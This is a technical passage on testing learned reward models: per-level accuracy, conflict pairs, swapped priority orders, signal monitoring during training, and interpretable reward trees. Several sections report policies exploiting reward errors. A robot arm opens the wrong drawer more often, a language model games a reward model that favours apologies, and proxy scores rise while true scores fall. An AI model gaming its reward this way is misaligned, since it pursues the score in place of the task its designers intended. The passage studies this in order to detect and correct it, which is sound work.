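The kind of disagreement helps locate the fault. If the tree ranked a pair by parcels but she prefers the lower-ranked run because it had fewer collisions, the collision threshold is too wide. If she rejects the higher-ranked run because it blocked an aisle, the list of signals is incomplete. If she clearly prefers one of two runs that the tree discarded, either fault could be the cause.

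The operator should also say how certain she is. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, asked 62 people for such ratings. On a task with a swinging pendulum, their preferences generally agreed with the true reward, slightly more so when they were more certain. Showing the operator some pairs twice gives a baseline, because her own consistency limits how reliably she can agree with the tree.

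### Accuracy at each level

The next check shows whether the reward model has learned the labels at every level. Suppose it orders 950 of 1,000 held-out pairs correctly.

| Level that decided the pair | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (collisions) | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 2 and 3 (parcels and energy) | 970 | 932 | 96% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The model may have learned nothing about collisions, even though its overall accuracy is high. It ranked 18 of the 30 collision pairs correctly, and random guessing would do at least that well 18% of the time. Ranking all 30 correctly would raise the overall accuracy only to 96.2%, so overall accuracy can't show whether the learned reward keeps the top priority.

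With 30 pairs, the true accuracy at level 1 could be between about 42% and 75%. With 300 pairs and the same measured accuracy, the range would be about 54% to 65%. The engineer should hold out whole runs, not just pairs, because the test is easier if the model has already trained on both runs in other pairs. If accuracy at level 1 is low, the engineer can add more collision pairs or give them more weight.

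In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in Robometer, a reward model that scores robots from camera images and a written instruction. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes opened the upper one. The probability that Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure was 0.850 across all failures, but only 0.539 for failures that opened the wrong drawer. A model that guesses would get 0.5.

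The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. That share was about 17%, so the figure for the other failures works out at about 0.91. Most of those failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

### Pairs in which the criteria conflict

A model can pass the accuracy test because the test pairs are too easy. Suppose it subtracts 15 points for a collision and adds 1 point per parcel. If no recorded run with a collision delivered more than 8 parcels beyond the collision-free run it was paired with, the model orders all of these pairs correctly. It would still score a run with one collision and 16 extra parcels higher than the collision-free run.

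The engineer can find this fault by building pairs of runs in which a small loss on the top criterion comes with a large gain on the lower ones. She starts with two runs that differ by one collision and adds parcels to the run with the collision until the model gives that run the higher reward. The number of parcels added is the learned exchange rate between parcels and collisions. She should test up to the most parcels the robot can deliver, and also give the run with the collision the lowest possible energy use.

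If the reward model takes the measured signals as its input, she can edit the numbers directly. But she should avoid impossible combinations, such as 20 parcels delivered without using energy, because the model's score for them means little. If the input is camera images, she needs a simulator, where she can replay a run with a box in the robot's way.

Conflict pairs can also show whether the model has learned to recognise collisions or something that usually accompanies them. If most recorded collisions happened at high speed, the engineer should compare a slow run that bumps into a shelf with a fast run that touches nothing. A model that has only learned to penalise speed will give the slow run the higher reward.

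When the top criterion has a threshold, the tester should try differences both below and above it. For example, if the threshold for distance from people is 2 centimetres, the tester could try differences of 1 and 3 centimetres.

### Swapping the order of the criteria

The fourth check is to swap two criteria in the priority order, relabel the pairs, and train a new reward model and policy. If the behaviour doesn't change, the order isn't influencing the policy.

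The engineer can save time by first counting how many labels change. For the robot's four runs, with the earlier thresholds of 0 collisions, 1 parcel and 5 units of energy, putting parcels before collisions reverses three of the six labels, all involving run C. Swapping parcels and energy reverses two. If a swap changes almost no labels, perhaps because two signals rise and fall together, training a new policy is pointless. If many labels change but the new reward model still ranks the runs as before, the problem is in the reward model.

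Bukharin and colleagues tested this in traffic-light control by changing the ranking of the reward signals. The policies did better on whichever signal moved up, but results on the hand-tuned reward became unstable when waiting time ranked low.

An engineer who looked only at the signal she moved up would have missed this problem. After a swap, she should record both the average and the worst cases for every signal. She should also train several policies for each order, since two policies trained on the same order can differ by chance.

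The traffic test shows that the order influences behaviour, but not that the priorities are strict, because a policy trained on a weighted sum would also change if someone raised the weight on waiting time. Only the conflict pairs show how much gain on a lower criterion offsets a loss on a higher one in the model.

### Watching the raw signals during training

A reward model that passes these tests can still fail during policy training, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the learned reward lowers the true one. It describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

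*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model trained on written grading criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. A learned reward can fail in the same way. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and the language model exploited this until training collapsed.

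An imperfect reward doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere but still ranks all outputs correctly. Errors do harm when they favour behaviour that training can increase.

The drawer experiment shows why the engineer needs to watch each signal separately. Luo and colleagues trained policies on different rewards, starting from a policy that opened the right drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with an uncertainty of about 3 to 5 points.

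| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, measured by the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

With both learned rewards, wrong-drawer failures rose along with success, so tracking only success would have hidden the problem. Training on the simulator's own measurement improved success without clearly increasing wrong-drawer failures, so the learned reward must have caused the increase. The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per reward. Wrong-drawer failures made up 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. The 14-point difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 25, but it is in the same direction as in the simulation.

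Luo and colleagues explain the effect with the formula behind Direct Preference Optimization, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by the exponential of its reward. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the ones it can replace. Suppose that of 100 warehouse runs before training, 60 deliver almost nothing and score 0, 20 are good and score 2, and 20 deliver many parcels but have a collision and score 1.5. Multiplying each count by the exponential of its score gives 60, 148 and 90. Good runs rise from 20% to 50% of the total, and runs with a collision rise from 20% to 30%.

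The model correctly ranks the good runs above the runs with a collision, but it wrongly ranks the runs with a collision above the idle ones. Under strict priorities, an idle robot that hits nothing should rank above a busy one that has a collision, so the engineer should include idle runs among the conflict pairs.

Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict failures before training in a second task, where the robot had to stack a cube next to a decoy. They predicted which of three cube arrangements would cause failures, and training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but not in the other two. They fixed the problem by redrawing the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress.

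The warehouse robot's signals are already available, so the engineer can plot collisions, parcels and energy next to the learned reward. If the reward and collisions rise together, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward or making a trade-off that the operator ruled out, and the engineer should stop training and correct the reward. But collisions are rare, so she needs about 1,100 runs before the change and as many after it to reliably detect a rise from 2 to 4 collisions per 100 runs.

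The signals can't reveal a fault that none of them measures, so someone should also watch a few of the runs with the highest learned reward, where exploits are most likely to appear. This would also reveal programs that run without solving anything.

### How a reward tree learns from comparisons

An engineer can use a reward model that people can read, such as a reward tree, instead of testing a neural network from outside. A reward tree is a decision tree that scores one state or step at a time. It might first test whether the robot is touching an obstacle, then whether the robot is carrying a parcel. Each path ends in a leaf with a fixed reward.

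Bewley and Lecue learn such a tree in four stages.

1. They estimate a return for every trajectory from people's answers. They use Thurstone's model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but has normally distributed errors. If someone is 84% sure that one run is better, the model treats the runs as one unit apart. The least-squares method then finds the returns that best fit all these gaps.
2. They divide each return equally among the trajectory's steps. The reward of a leaf is the average for all the steps that fall into it. If six steps come from a run worth 1 point per step and two from a run worth 0, the leaf's reward is 0.75.
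3. They grow the tree by splitting one leaf at a time. The program tries every feature and cut-off value and chooses the split that most reduces the variation within the leaves.
4. They prune the tree by merging leaves again, and keep the version with the lowest sum of prediction error and a penalty for each leaf.

The successor method, by Bewley and colleagues, uses the Bradley–Terry model in the first stage. It also chooses the splits that result in the fewest wrongly predicted preferences, since reducing variation is only loosely related to predicting preferences correctly. After receiving new answers, it regrows the tree from scratch, because continuing from the old tree tended to preserve poor early splits.

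They tested the method on three simulated aircraft tasks with 1,000 error-free answers from a program. The table shows how much performance the policies lost compared with policies trained on the true reward. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the policy did no better than random. The figures are medians of ten repetitions.

| Task | Neural network | Successor's tree | Tree with the original splitting rule |
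|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chasing another aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The neural network did best on every task, but the successor's tree, with about 20 leaves, came close on two. Performance didn't fall much for either kind of model until more than about 20% of the answers were wrong.

An engineer can read a reward tree to see which parts of the true reward it captured. In the chase task, the true reward had a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree contained that rule. In a separate test of 500 flights, the policy broke the limit only eight times. The true reward also set an ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, but the lowest distance in the tree's rules was 43.3. The tree also used features that the true reward did not use.

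To check priorities, the engineer has to read the rewards in the leaves as well as the rules. The first criterion in a comparison tree always takes priority, but a collision test at the top of a reward tree may not, because the rewards from all steps add up. If touching an obstacle subtracts 5 points and each parcel adds 1, six extra parcels outweigh a collision.

### Trees that train like neural networks

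Earlier reward trees need hand-made features, such as altitude or distance. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, present a type of tree that can learn directly from images. Each branching point sends a state left with the probability

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta(w \cdot x + b)\big)},$$

where $x$ is the state, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. The reward is the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Because small changes in $w$ and $b$ change the reward smoothly, the whole tree can train with the Bradley–Terry loss, like a neural network.

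After training, the engineer can keep this average, called the soft reward, or use only the value of the most likely leaf, called the hard reward. If a state has a 70% chance of going left to a leaf worth 1 and a 30% chance of going right to a leaf worth 0, the soft reward is 0.7 and the hard reward is 1. She can trace a score to a few decisions only if she uses the hard reward.

In a grid world with images of the digits 0 to 9, policies reached 97.3% of the best possible return with the soft reward, 92.9% with the hard reward and 97.7% with a neural network. The differences were larger on two Atari games. On Breakout, the best soft version scored 29.3, the best hard version 16.6 and the neural network 48.9, averaged over the middle half of the results. On Beam Rider, the scores were 94.9, 64.1 and 254.9.

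The trees did reveal faults before any policy training. In one task, an agent had to keep a pole upright on a cart without letting the cart leave its track. Almost all the tree's decisions depended on the angle of the pole, and none captured the limits of the track. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge. The policy trained with the hard reward scored a perfect 200 in the standard test, but only about 8 when the cart started near the edge, compared with 172 for a policy trained on the true reward. The neural network's policy also failed there, but its fault became visible only after policy training.

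### The limits of a readable reward

Trees are easier to read because they are less expressive. Every state in a leaf gets the same reward, so a tree with five bands of energy use can't distinguish two values in the same band. Combining five bands of energy use with five bands of distance can take 25 leaves. This may explain why the successor's tree did worst on the following task, where the true reward is a weighted sum.

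Rules that combine several features could represent such rewards with fewer leaves, but Bewley, Lawry and Richards (*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) avoid them because they are far harder to interpret when there are many features. Larger trees are also hard to read. Kalra and Brown struggled to work out how their tree for ten digits made its decisions, although it had only four levels of branching.

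A reward tree that is easy to read may still be wrong. Bewley and Lecue trained a simulated car to reach a goal, using human comparisons of recorded runs. The car always started facing right, and in most successful runs it drove straight ahead. The tree therefore penalised leaving a narrow corridor and even gave some reward for facing away from the goal. Under some of the resulting policies, the car made no attempt to reach the goal when it lay behind the car. The cause was easy to find in the tree, but only for someone who knew that these rules were mistakes.

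In another experiment, the tree rewarded a moon lander for being close to the ground, regardless of its speed, and the lander crashed. After the human feedback stopped, its true performance gradually declined while the learned reward stayed high. A second run spread the same number of answers over more of the training. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the lander touched down more gently. With one participant and one run of each kind, this is limited evidence for collecting answers over a longer period, but it shows that a tree with a plausible rule can still lack another rule the task needs. Comparing a gentle landing with a crash at the same spot would have exposed the fault before training.
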